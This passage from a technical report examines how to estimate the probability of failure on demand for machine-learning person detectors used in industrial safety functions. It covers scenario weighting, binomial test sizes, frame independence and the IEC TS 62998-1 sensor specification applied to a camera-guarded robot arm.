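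A developer might well make "authorised" the positive class, since the system is built to recognise authorised people. Recall would then measure how reliably staff get in, and it would leave out the dangerous error, a false positive. Accuracy, which reaches 97% in the best version of the prototype, counts both kinds of error together. In 1,000 approaches, 40 of them by unauthorised people, an accuracy of 97% means 30 errors. All 30 could be refusals of staff, or the gate could have opened in 30 of the 40 unauthorised approaches. If the tester instead makes "unauthorised" the positive class, each wrongly opened gate is a false negative, and one minus recall is again the candidate for the probability of failure on demand.

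## Measuring recall over a defined set of scenarios

The same detector can have very different PFDs in two plants if people crouch more often in one of them. Testers therefore sort demands into scenarios, or kinds of situation, and measure recall in each. To calculate a PFD from the results, they also need to know how often each scenario occurs in use.

### Weighting scenarios by how often they occur

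Let $w_i$ be the share of demands that belong to scenario $i$, and $r_i$ the recall per demand in that scenario. If every demand belongs to exactly one scenario and the rest of the chain works, then

$$\mathrm{PFD} = \sum_i w_i (1 - r_i), \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1.$$

The shares are a coarse version of the operational profile. Take a detector with three scenarios:

| Scenario | Share of demands | Recall | Contribution to PFD |
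|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, good light | 0.90 | 0.999 | 0.0009 |
| Upright, poor light | 0.09 | 0.98 | 0.0018 |
| Crouching or partly hidden | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.0030 |
| All demands | 1.00 | | 0.0057 |

The rarest scenario causes more than half of the failures. A tester who collects the same number of cases from each scenario and divides total misses by total cases gets (0.001 + 0.02 + 0.30)/3 = 0.107, which is nearly nineteen times too high. A tester who films only upright people in good light gets 0.001, which is a more dangerous mistake because it is too low.

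The result is just as sensitive to the shares. If crouching or hidden people make up 3% of the demands and the first share drops to 88%, the same detector has a PFD of 0.0117, which is outside the SIL 2 band. Each percentage point moved from the easiest scenario to the hardest adds about 0.003, and the PFD reaches the limit of 0.01 when the hardest share is about 2.4%. Probably few plants know such a share to within a percentage point, so the calculation should use the highest share the operator considers plausible.

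*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) illustrates the same effect with a network that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. The accuracy is 90.7% for the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany, and both testers can calculate this figure by reweighting their own results to that ratio.

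For a railway or a road, the hard part is getting the weights. Wiesbrock starts from an ontology, a structured list of the objects and conditions in the operational design domain (the stated conditions under which the system must work), and assigns a probability to each combination. Nobody could enter all these probabilities by hand, so the modeller specifies only how often each property occurs and how some properties depend on others, such as fewer pedestrians in rain, and an algorithm computes the rest. He reports that even rough models gave much better estimates than test sets that cover combinations of properties without regard to frequency.

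*Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) divides the input space into small cells, estimates how often the network errs in each, and weights the cells by the operational profile. The result is a misclassification probability per input, which still needs to be converted to a probability of failure per demand.

### How many demands a test needs

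Suppose that $n$ independent demands, drawn in their real proportions, produce $k$ misses. The true miss rate may be higher than $k/n$. The exact binomial upper limit, named after Clopper and Pearson, is the rate $p_U$ at which a test would produce $k$ or fewer misses only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} p_U^{\,j} (1-p_U)^{n-j} = 0.05.$$

With no misses, only the term $(1-p_U)^n$ remains. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below $p$, a failure-free test therefore needs

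$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-p)}.$$

| PFD below | Upper limit of | Failure-free demands for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | SIL 1 | 29 |
| 10⁻² | SIL 2 | 299 |
| 10⁻³ | SIL 3 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁴ | SIL 4 | 29,956 |

These figures apply if the detector can use the whole failure budget. For the camera in the locked enclosure, the hardware accounts for 0.00438 of the 0.01, so the detector's probability of failure on demand has to stay below 0.00562. Demonstrating this takes 532 demands without a miss.

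They are also minimum figures, and a detector with a true miss rate below 0.01 will often fail such a short test. The three-scenario detector, with its true miss rate of 0.0057, has only an 18% chance of completing 299 demands without a miss. The tester can plan for some misses, since one miss in 473 demands, or two in 628, also shows a rate below 0.01. But the tester must fix the number of permitted misses beforehand. Adding demands after each miss until the result looks good would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

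Wiesbrock gives a formula for choosing a test size that is fair to both sides. Let the limit be 0.01 and the detector's true rate 0.005. If the tester wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting this detector, and at most a 5% chance of accepting one that sits at the limit, the test needs about 3,100 demands, ten times the minimum. (His formulas use the normal approximation, which is adequate here. It breaks down when there are no misses, because his confidence interval then has zero width, as though ten clean demands had proved the detector perfect.)

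Fraunhofer IKS works through a smaller case in which a traffic-sign network finds 470 construction signs and misses 10. Recall is 98%, but the lower end of the 95% interval is 96%, so a cautious engineer has to assume a miss rate of 4% rather than 2%. The institute then lowers the 96% figure to about 95% by including evidence on calibration, meaning how well the network's confidence scores match its actual success rate. This second step is less convincing because, once the threshold is fixed, each sign is either found or missed, and poor calibration would not change the count.

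### Ten thousand frames of fifty people

A tester films fifty people walking into a danger zone and takes 200 frames of each, and the detector finds the person in all 10,000 frames. Each entry is one demand, so the test has only fifty demands. With no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 0.058, in the SIL 1 band. Treating the frames as 10,000 independent demands would wrongly lower that limit to 0.0003, in the SIL 3 band.

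The frames add so little because neighbouring ones show the same coat, posture and overhead lamp. A detector that finds somebody in one frame will very probably find them in the next, so the later frame is hardly a new test. Overlapping clips from one video have the same problem. Even the count of fifty overstates the number of independent tests if everybody wore the same overalls on the same afternoon.

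*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) describes independence as a reasonable assumption when demands are rare and the software and its surroundings effectively reset between them. A network that processes each image separately has no memory to reset, but its surroundings do not always reset, since a fitter who crouches at the same valve every week creates the same demand each time. A test plan should therefore vary people, clothing, days and sites about as much as they vary in use, and a repeated entry by the same person under the same conditions should count as little or no new evidence.

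The same resemblance can undermine the separation between training and test data. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, warn that nearly identical images from one sequence can end up in both sets, and that recordings from the same neighbourhoods can make the sets dependent even when no image repeats. Splitting the data by person, site or journey avoids the first problem and reduces the second.

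### Whether any test set can be representative

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* argues that for most image tasks no test set will ever be large enough. Dataset builders usually choose some classes, set a quota of images for each, and fill the quotas from search engines or with their own cameras. The usual confidence limits do not apply because the result is not a random sample of all the images the network will process.

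The paper then calculates how large the error can be. Let the population contain $N$ images and the test set $n$ of them. Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance across the population of whether the network is right, and $\rho$ the correlation between an image being in the test set and the network being right about it. The mean squared error of the measured accuracy is

$$\mathrm{MSE} = E[\rho^2] \times \frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right) \times \sigma^2.$$

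A tester cannot calculate $\rho$ from the test set, because that would require knowing the network's accuracy on the images outside it. The only general bound on $\rho^2$ leaves a possible error of about $\sigma^2$, however many images the tester collects. The paper gives an example in which the test set contains half of all possible images, the correlation is 0.1 and the variance is 1/4. The typical error is then 5 percentage points, no better than for a random sample of 100 images. If there are 10²⁰ possible images, half is 5 × 10¹⁹, and the paper concludes that a tester would need at least that many to get within 5 points.

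That conclusion does not follow, because it assumes the correlation stays at 0.1 for smaller test sets. The paper's own bound, $\rho^2 \le n/(N-n)$, rules out a correlation that high for any sample smaller than about 1% of the population. For a million images out of 10²⁰, $\rho$ cannot exceed 10⁻⁷. The error can still be large, because the formula divides by a tiny $n/N$, but its size cannot be inferred from the fraction of the population in the test set alone. For example, a hundred random images are as informative about a population of 10²⁰ images as about a population of one million.

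The variance of 1/4 is the highest possible and occurs when a network is right half of the time. At an accuracy of 0.995, the variance is about 0.005, and the error in the illustration falls from 5 percentage points to 0.7. But 0.7 points is still more than the miss rate of 0.5%.

Biased selection of test cases is still a problem. Suppose that demands the detector would miss are half as likely to get into the test as those it would find, because bad weather and awkward postures are harder to film. A true miss rate of 0.01 would then be measured as about 0.005. This bias is the same with 300 cases as with 3 million, but the larger test makes the tester more confident in the wrong number.

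How serious this problem is depends on the application. According to the paper, some domains have a process that supplies something close to a random sample, such as every X-ray taken in one hospital over a year. A fixed camera could similarly record every entry into its zone. But if entries happen less than once a year, collecting 299 of them from one enclosure would take about three centuries. The operator would have to pool data from several hundred similar plants or stage the entries, and staged entries would again be a selected sample.

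As an alternative, the paper recommends examining how the network reaches its decisions. This could expose a network that recognises ships by the water around them, but it doesn't produce a probability that an engineer can use in a PFD calculation.

### Sampling each scenario separately

A tester who knows each scenario's share of demands can choose how many cases to collect from each scenario and weight the results by those shares afterwards. In this method, called stratified sampling, the PFD estimate is the weighted sum of the measured miss rates. For a given total number of cases, the estimate is most precise when the number from each scenario is proportional to $w_i\sqrt{r_i(1-r_i)}$.

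For the three-scenario detector, this rule divides 3,000 demands into about 1,870, 830 and 300 cases. A random sample would contain only about 30 crouching or hidden people. The rule lowers the standard error of the estimated PFD from 0.0014 to 0.0008, and a random sample would need nearly 8,200 demands to reach the lower figure. The tester needs rough estimates of the recalls beforehand, which a small pilot test can supply.

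The Clopper–Pearson limit does not apply directly to a weighted sum, and Wiesbrock notes that reweighting old test results changes their significance levels. A safe but pessimistic method is to calculate a separate upper limit for each of the three scenarios at 98.3% confidence and take the weighted sum of the limits. The chance that at least one limit is too low is then at most 5%.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* points out that weights can correct the balance between scenarios but not a biased selection of cases within one. If "crouching or partly hidden" contains only people who crouch in the open, changing its weight cannot account for people hidden behind a pallet. This bias does not distort the measured recall if the detector fails equally often on every case in the scenario. Wiesbrock calls this condition the uniformity hypothesis and uses it to decide when to stop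 subdividing, though he concedes that a modeller can hardly ever achieve it systematically.

Where the shares are unknown or disputed, a developer can instead set a requirement for the worst scenario. The PFD is a weighted average of the scenarios' miss rates, so if every miss rate is below 0.01, the PFD is below 0.01 under any operational profile. The three-scenario detector fails this requirement because it has a miss rate of 0.30 for crouching or hidden people. Testing the requirement takes at least 299 demands in each scenario, or 14,950 for a list of fifty. A finer list makes the uniformity hypothesis more plausible but increases the number of demands needed.

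Fairness is another reason to look at each group. Wiesbrock describes a train that misses people with light skin in 10⁻¹⁰ of cases and people with dark skin in 2 × 10⁻⁸. If the two groups are equally common, the average failure rate roughly meets a requirement of 10⁻⁸, but the rate for people with dark skin is 200 times higher than for people with light skin. He concludes that the requirement should hold for each group separately.

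### Scenarios missing from the list

All of these methods start from a list of scenarios that someone has to write. *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024, in the journal of the Safety-Critical Systems Club) uses data-quality metrics to look for gaps. One metric, *k-projection coverage*, checks whether every combination of $k$ labels, such as "rain" with "night" for $k = 2$, appears at least once in the test data. If a combination is missing, the tester adds data for it and measures performance again. A clear drop in performance means the new data have exposed a weakness.

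They tried this on two networks. The first recognises stop signs, and its original data came from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. The second marks the pixels belonging to railway track, and they used 1,000 test images from the RailSem19 dataset for it. For the railway network they report mean IoU, the overlap score averaged over classes.

| Component and measure | Original test data | Changed test data |
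|---|---|---|
| Stop signs, false-negative rate | 3.33% | 32.6% with snow |
| Stop signs, false-negative rate | 3.33% | 98.33% on images altered to complete the coverage of neuron activity |
| Railway track, mean IoU | 57.68% | 43.87% with fog |
| Railway track, mean IoU | 57.89% | just under 5% with sensor noise |

Before the change, the railway data covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but it included no fog. The test images showed sunny, rainy and cloudy weather. Because the team had selected the labels by hand, the metric could only check combinations of things that somebody had already thought of. A single image is enough to cover a combination, so high coverage gives no information about recall within it.

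Sahu and Carlan made the snow, fog and noise artificially because collecting new images would have taken too many resources. The drops therefore show that the networks are sensitive to these alterations, but real snow may have a larger or smaller effect. The altered images behind the 98.33% need not resemble anything a car's camera will record.

The snow result gives a false-negative rate for stop signs in snow, but not how common such signs are. If 2% of stop signs appeared in snow and the simulated rate were correct, the overall false-negative rate would rise from 3.3% to 3.9%.

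They also added a runtime monitor, which rejects images that activate the network in unfamiliar ways. Among the snow images it accepted, the false-negative rate fell from 32.6% to 7.9%. Each rejected image of a stop sign counts as another miss unless the car responds safely, as with the undecided cases of an emergency brake.

The weighted formula can include an allowance for what nobody listed. Let $u$ be the share of demands that fit no scenario on the list, and assume that the detector misses all of them. Then

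$$\mathrm{PFD} \le (1-u)\sum_i w_i(1-r_i) + u.$$

The listed scenarios contribute 0.0057, so the total stays below 0.01 only if $u$ is below about 0.43%, or one demand in 230. Supporting this with 95% confidence requires observing about 700 randomly selected real demands and finding that every one fits the list. These observations don't require the detector, so they can be made long before it is ready, for instance from old camera recordings or records of entries.

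Assuming that the detector misses everything unfamiliar is pessimistic, since a rare case is not necessarily a difficult one, as Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch remark. They add that nobody can anticipate all rare cases on the road, and that the combined probability of rare events may be too high to neglect. Keeping $u$ this small may well be the hardest part of the argument for a road vehicle, because its surroundings are far harder to describe than those of a fenced machine with one door.

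### Wrong labels, repeated tests and simulated scenes

A recall test compares the detector's output with labels, which can also be wrong. Suppose that 10,000 people enter a zone and the detector misses 50, a rate of 0.005. Annotators working from the same images overlook 45 of those 50 because they stand in deep shadow. The test then records 5 misses among 9,955 people, a rate of about 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band although the true rate is in the SIL 2 band. Errors in the other direction are less dangerous but can change the measured rate by a similar amount. If the annotators label all 10,000 people but also mark 50 who are not there, and the detector ignores those 50, the measured rate roughly doubles to 0.01.

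The label error rate therefore has to be considerably lower than the miss rate that the test is meant to show. Checking every recorded miss by hand takes little effort and removes labels for people who weren't there. People overlooked by both the labeller and the detector aren't recorded as misses, so finding them requires a second source, such as a door switch or a light curtain. Staged entries avoid the problem because the tester knows who walked in.

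*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) explicitly allows for doubtful data. Its cone detector has 2,334 hits and 106 misses, a recall of 95.66%. The method divides this evidence into 0.9558 of belief, 0.0434 of disbelief and 0.0008 of uncertainty. The uncertainty is so small because it depends only on the number of cases. The method therefore adds more to reflect insufficient knowledge about the quality of the dataset. How much to add is a judgement, and more cases from the same dataset would not help to make it.

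Reusing a test set creates a different bias. A detector with a true miss rate of 0.01 has a 5% chance of passing a failure-free test of 299 demands. If a team runs twenty such detectors through the same test and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Successive versions of one network share many errors, so the real chance is lower, but the best of several results is still too optimistic. If the team fixes the number of attempts at twenty in advance, 597 demands are enough to keep the chance of any such detector passing to 5%. This correction stops working once developers study the failures and retrain on similar images. Abrecht and colleagues recommend a test set that developers never see, and warn that even a hidden set leaks information through repeated scoring.

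Simulation solves several of these problems. The exact position of each simulated person is known, the tester can generate thousands of independent demands, and crouching people in fog are as easy to include as anyone else. Wiesbrock suggests combining his method with generated scenes for this reason. But the binomial limit then applies to failures in the simulator, and running more scenes will not show whether simulated fog is easier for the detector than real fog. A tester can measure the difference in recall by running matching real and simulated demands in scenarios where both are possible, but must assume that the difference is similar in scenarios too dangerous to stage.

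### Adding earlier evidence and field data

An assessor often has reasons for confidence before the test begins, such as careful development or a good record with similar detectors. Bayesian inference combines these reasons with the test results, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, stating how probable every possible miss rate is, and hardly anybody can justify one. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a few statements about the prior and gives the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with them would produce.

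Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the miss probability per demand is at most 0.001, and wants to be 95% sure that it is below 0.01. Write $\theta$ for the initial confidence, $\varepsilon$ for the 0.001 and $b$ for the 0.01. The least favourable prior puts $\theta$ exactly at $\varepsilon$ and the rest just above $b$. After $n$ demands without a miss, the confidence is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-b)^n}.$$

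An assessor who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after 83 demands, compared with 299 without prior evidence. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 326. The saving comes entirely from the initial confidence, so an assessor who cannot defend the 90% cannot justify the shorter test. The Bayesian 95% is the assessor's probability that the claim is true, while the classical 95% describes how often the test procedure would mislead. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) says that the initial confidence has to be high enough to make testing worthwhile at all, so that unreliable systems do not use up the budget.

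If an assessor allows that the detector might be perfect, a single miss removes all guaranteed confidence, and no number of later successes restores it. This is because, in the least favourable prior, the 90% was all on perfection, which the miss has disproved. If the assessor rules out miss rates below 10⁻⁴ from the start, 538 successes alongside the one miss bring the confidence back to 95%.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, find the same behaviour for a driving monitor that can fail by a false alarm or by a miss. They show that a log that counts failures without recording their type can lead to conclusions that are too optimistic. In one example, the number of further successes needed is understated by three orders of magnitude. Their failure probability is the probability of either error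 per call of the monitor, so it is not a PFD. Recall can be estimated from a log only if the log also records the number of demands. One of their illustrative logs has 50,000 calls with two false alarms and two misses, which gives a recall of 0.90 if 20 of those calls required action and 0.9999 if 20,000 did.

They also find that if independence is in doubt, confidence rises at first as successes accumulate but later falls towards zero. This is because a very long run without failure starts to look like a long stretch of easy conditions, which an unreliable monitor could also get through without failing. An earlier paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025), derives the worst-case probability that software will handle its next $m$ demands, which may be more useful to an operator than confidence in a limit.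 That result assumes independence, and Salako and Muhammad caution that small departures from it can matter a great deal.

Field data have the advantage of including demands in their real proportions, even those that nobody listed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies conservative Bayesian inference to road tests of automated vehicles, where some failures are to be expected, unlike in earlier uses of the method. However, it is hard to tell from field data when a demand occurred. If a monitor brakes and nothing happens, the braking may have prevented a collision or may have been unnecessary. Salako and Muhammad describe how analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking, usually by simulation. Salako and Muhammad's model does not include the uncertainty in those judgements. Identifying demands is easier in a factory, where the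 new detector can run alongside an existing light curtain that registers each entry and still stops the machine if the detector misses somebody.

All of this evidence applies only to one version of the network. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the time between significant updates, which include further training or a new decision threshold. After retraining, the old recall figure is no longer valid, even if average performance has improved, because the new network may miss people the old one detected. If the recordings include the raw images and nobody has used them for the retraining, engineers can replay them through the new version and count again.

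## A person detector beside a robot arm: failures per hour and failures per demand

A robot arm in an open factory hall has no locked door in front of it, so people may walk up to it many times in a shift. The function that stops the arm therefore works in high-demand mode, where standards limit the number of dangerous failures per hour. A recall test gives the share of misses, which is not an hourly rate. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS (2026) compare a measured false-negative rate directly with an hourly limit. The paper discloses its data and assumptions, so a reader can redo the calculation in the right units and see how much the result changes.

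### The cell and its safety requirement

Workers move freely through the hall, sometimes carrying tool boxes, and automated guided vehicles bring goods. Three ceiling cameras watch the area around a fixed robot arm from different angles and record colour and depth images. When the system detects a person, the arm must stop. When it detects only a vehicle, the arm and the vehicle both keep moving, because the team does not regard a collision between them as a safety hazard.

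The team's risk assessment led to the requirement that a forceful collision between the arm and a person be improbable. One resulting sub-goal is that the network must have a "sufficiently low" false-negative rate within the operational design domain. To quantify this, Kurzidem and colleagues chose performance level (PL) b from ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems of machines. Level b covers average frequencies from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, the less strict part of SIL 1. The limit is therefore 10⁻⁵ per hour, or one dangerous failure in about eleven years of continuous operation.

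### From one miss in four to nine frames

The test set has 2,520 frames, in which the team marked 7,532 persons. The network missed 1,897 of them, a false-negative rate of about 0.2518. That is far too high for a decision based on one frame, so Kurzidem and colleagues suggest combining several. If the function fails only when the network misses the person in all of $n$ consecutive frames, and the misses are independent, they need

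$$0.2518^{\,n} < 10^{-5}, \qquad n > \frac{\ln 10^{-5}}{\ln 0.2518} \approx 8.35.$$

Eight frames give 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and nine give 4.1 × 10⁻⁶, so they conclude that nine frames satisfy the requirement.

They attach a condition to this themselves. The samples must be statistically independent, which they equate with having no systematic errors or functional insufficiencies. They then list three groups of insufficiencies that they found in their own system:

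- **Occlusion:** a box that somebody is carrying can hide most of that person from a camera.
- **Unusual poses:** the network may miss people who crouch, lie on the floor or bend down to tie a shoe, because most training images show people upright.
- **Unexpected appearance:** a fire-protection suit, for example, can make a person unrecognisable to the network.

Each of these usually lasts for many frames, so the condition fails for the people the network is most likely to miss. Kurzidem and colleagues do not claim otherwise, and they leave the remedies to another round of development. They rely on the three cameras to deal with occlusion, suggest more varied training images for unexpected clothing, and choose a conventional motion detector as a backup for unusual poses.

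### Converting the hourly limit

Even if the frames are independent, the two sides of the inequality can't be compared directly. The left side is the probability of missing a person in all nine frames of a window, and the right side is a rate of failures per hour. To compare them, an engineer has to know how many times per hour someone needs the arm to stop.

Suppose that there are $D$ demands per hour and that the function fails on each with probability $q$. It then fails $qD$ times an hour on average. If the hourly limit is $L$, the requirement is

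$$qD < L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q < \frac{L}{D}.$$

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* gives the same rule in the form $P > 1 - L/D$, where $P$ is the probability of an acceptable output. For a detector that either finds a person in time or doesn't, $P$ is recall per demand. The paper bases the rule on IEC TS 62998-1 (*Safety of machinery*, 2019), a specification for protective sensors.

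With ten demands an hour, the limit for PL b becomes 10⁻⁵/10 = 10⁻⁶ per demand. Ten frames give 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, slightly above the limit, so the cell needs eleven. The table covers other demand rates and shows how far a person moving at 1.6 m/s travels during the required frames if the cameras take ten frames a second.

| Demands | Permitted miss probability per demand | Frames needed, if independent | Distance walked |
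|---|---|---|---|
| One a day | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 7 | 1.1 m |
| One an hour | 10⁻⁵ | 9 | 1.4 m |
| Ten an hour | 10⁻⁶ | 11 | 1.8 m |
| One a minute | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 12 | 1.9 m |

Nine frames are thus the right answer for one demand an hour. This may be more than a coincidence. IEC TS 62998-1 sorts sensors into performance classes from A to F, and *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* reproduces the limit for each class. The paper pairs class E with SIL 3. If the other classes follow the performance and integrity levels in order, dividing the hourly limit by the limit per demand gives the demand rate behind each value:

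| Class | Permitted failure probability per demand | Hourly limit of the matching level | Implied demand rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ (PL a) | one a day |
| B | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ (PL b) | one an hour |
| C | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ (PL c) | one an hour |
| D | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁶ (PL d, SIL 2) | four an hour |
| E | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ (PL e, SIL 3) | four an hour |
| F | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | four an hour |

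The round demand rates suggest the pairing is right. For class B the two limits have the same digits, and Kurzidem and colleagues cite both ISO 13849-1 and IEC TS 62998 for their limit. They may have meant the class B value and given it the wrong unit. If so, their comparison is sound for a cell with at most one demand an hour, but a busier cell needs a stricter limit.

If the frames are independent, the mistake is easy to correct. Each extra frame divides the miss probability by about four, so two more frames are enough to offset ten times as many demands. Extra frames may not help if the frames are not independent. If the network misses people in a certain pose in every frame, a limit of 10⁻⁶ allows that pose in at most one entry in a million. At ten entries an hour and 4,000 working hours a year, that is one entry every 25 years, and a pose such as bending to tie a shoe occurs more often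 than that.

Testing the limit directly is hardly possible either. By the binomial formula, showing a miss probability below 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence takes about three million entries without a miss, or 34 years of continuous operation at ten entries an hour. Multiplying frame miss probabilities together gives a very small number only by assuming that the misses are independent, and the 7,532 annotations are not a test of that assumption. The method is appealing because it seems to need so much less data.

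### When the arm may start again

The conversion treats each entry as one chance to fail, which is only true if the arm stays still after it has stopped. Suppose instead that it restarts by itself whenever nine frames in a row show nobody. Ten people an hour enter the cell and stay for a minute each, so a camera taking ten frames a second records 6,000 frames an hour with a person in them. Even if the misses are independent, the expected number of runs of nine or more misses is about

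$$6000 \times (1 - 0.2518) \times 0.2518^{\,9} \approx 0.018 \text{ per hour}.$$

The arm would start moving with somebody beside it about once in 55 hours, or about 1,800 times the PL b limit. The designers could make the arm wait for fifteen empty frames before it moves, which brings the rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour if, as before, the frames are assumed to be independent. Or they could require a worker to restart the arm by hand from outside the cell, which is safer because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

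### What the 0.25 measures

The study counts misses per annotated person, and each frame contains three on average. The function only outputs whether anybody is in the area. If three people stand there and the network finds one, the arm stops, but the test records two misses. The miss rate per annotated person can therefore be higher than the rate at which the function overlooks everybody in a frame. When one person enters alone, the arm stops only if the network finds that person.

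Kurzidem and colleagues point out that if one of the three cameras does not capture a person, the other two can compensate. They do not report how often all three miss the same person at the same moment, which would be closer to a failure of the function. If the cameras' misses were independent, that rate would be 0.2518³, or about 0.016, and the cameras would collect the nine images in only three moments. Different angles help with a person half hidden by a box, but much less with somebody in a fire-protection suit, who looks unfamiliar from every side.

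The IEC's sensor committee has noticed the same problem. A companion document on sensor technologies and algorithms, IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), tells designers who use several fixed cameras to consider how similar an object's physical properties are from different perspectives and whether objects could be obscured anywhere in the protected zone.

The team also made the test set hard on purpose, looking for situations in which typical detectors struggle and including people who were hidden or fully covered. The miss rate in ordinary use may therefore well be much lower than 0.25. If that rate were 0.05 per frame, five independent frames would meet the limit of 10⁻⁶.

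### The distance that nine frames cost

Kurzidem and colleagues assume in their operational design domain that people walk at up to 1.6 m/s. At ten frames a second, nine frames take 0.9 seconds, and a person covers about 1.4 m in that time. An outstretched hand moving at 2 m/s, their limit for arms and legs, covers 1.8 m. The robot arm then needs more time to brake. The distance covered during the nine frames and the braking has to fit between the edge of the monitored zone and the nearest point that the robot arm can reach.

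Most people would be detected before they came that close. If misses are independent, the network would detect three quarters of them in the first frame and 98% within three. But the calculation counts a detection in any of the nine frames as a success, so the zone has to be deep enough for a detection in the ninth to be in time. If the zone is only 1 m deep, a detection in the ninth frame comes after the person has reached the arm, and the demand has failed even though the software worked as intended.

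A camera running at thirty frames a second would cut the 1.4 m to 0.5 m. But a walking person moves only about 5 cm between frames at that rate, so consecutive images are even more alike and the assumption of independence is harder to defend.

If one detection in nine frames is enough to stop the arm, a single false detection will also stop it. An eight-hour shift at ten frames a second has 288,000 frames, so to average no more than one false stop per shift, the network must raise false alarms in no more than one frame in 288,000. Requiring two detections before the arm stops would reduce false stops, but meeting the limit of 10⁻⁶ would then take thirteen independent frames instead of eleven, and the distance would grow from 1.8 m to 2.1 m.

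### What IEC TS 62998-1 asks of a safety sensor

The specification fills a gap between two kinds of standard. Product standards such as IEC 61496 cover familiar devices in typical indoor conditions and assume that the sensor detects adults' body parts by their shape and reflectivity. General functional-safety standards can cover any technology, but IEC notes that they give too little guidance on preventing a sensor from missing its object in certain environmental conditions. Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022) write in *REDA* that a sensor system that is safe in the functional-safety sense can still be unsuitable for perceiving its surroundings.

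IEC TS 62998-1 therefore concentrates on the sensing itself. The manufacturer must define the zone in which the sensor protects people, the kinds of object it must detect and their physical properties, and the environmental influences it must withstand. An annex gives body measurements of children. The document also covers simulation, test plans, combining several sensors and the information users must receive. Its scope includes telling people apart from other objects, which the robot cell needs.

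Two of its definitions affect what counts as a false negative. A "failure to danger" is a failure that leaves the sensor unable to perform its safety function "within the stated response time". A late detection is therefore a dangerous failure, and a manufacturer who combines nine frames has to include the time they take in the response time. A "loss of detection capability" occurs when the sensor does not detect the object within the limits of use the manufacturer has specified. The manufacturer could improve the sensor's figures by excluding crouching people from those limits, but the factory would then have to ensure by other means that nobody crouches near the arm.

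According to a note in the 2019 edition, the definition of "failure" does not apply to items consisting only of software, so the limits are difficult to apply to a network alone. A missed person can still be a loss of detection by the complete sensor, so it makes more sense to apply the limits to the cameras, computer and network together.

### Applying the specification to a learned component

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) argues that the same numerical limits should be usable for sensors and learned components, because the outputs of both vary with their surroundings. The paper's example is a network that measures the distance to an object, with measurement errors assumed to be normally distributed. For an error to be likely enough to fall within the acceptable range, that range has to extend about 4.4 standard deviations to either side for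 class B and about 5.6 for class E.

This is reasonable for ordinary measurement noise, but it does not carry over well to a person detector. When a network misses somebody, it reports no distance to that person, so there is no distance error to measure. No plausible number of distance measurements would show how often these misses occur, because they don't belong to the bell curve. For a detector, $P$ has to be estimated by counting demands and how many of them the detector misses.

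The paper compares this numerical method with four others: an independent safety monitor, redundant networks, an assessment of the development process, and evidence from long use. It scores each method on cost and difficulty, and the numerical method and long use tie for the lowest, and so best, total. The paper acknowledges that long use has a serious drawback, because the software must stay unchanged and developers therefore cannot retrain the network. IEC TS 62998-1 does not cover evidence from long use. The paper also cautions that the specification was not widely used in 2020, and that each industry should discuss whether it suits learned systems.

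Meltebrink and colleagues built a test stand that illustrates how to count demands on a sensor. It stands outdoors on farmland and moves a child-sized dummy into the sensor's detection zone from different directions at up to 2.3 m/s. Every six milliseconds it records where the dummy is and whether the sensor reports an object, so a tester can see whether the sensor responded to each entry and how far the dummy had got when first detected. Runs start every three hours, and also when it rains or fog comes up. The stand was designed for agricultural machines, and a single upright dummy cannot reveal problems with crouching people or unusual clothing. But the same procedure with varied people in a robot cell (and the arm switched off) would measure recall per demand directly, without raising a per-frame rate to the ninth power.

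### The draft that is to replace it

IEC is turning the 2019 specification into a full international standard. It circulated the committee draft for vote, which the Slovenian standards institute lists as IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), on 6 February 2026, and voting closed on 1 May. According to the Serbian institute's entry for IEC's *Safety of machinery*, the draft was approved on 15 May 2026 to proceed as a final draft, and the next stage is dated 26 February 2027. The text can still change, and its cover page carries a warning not to use it for reference.

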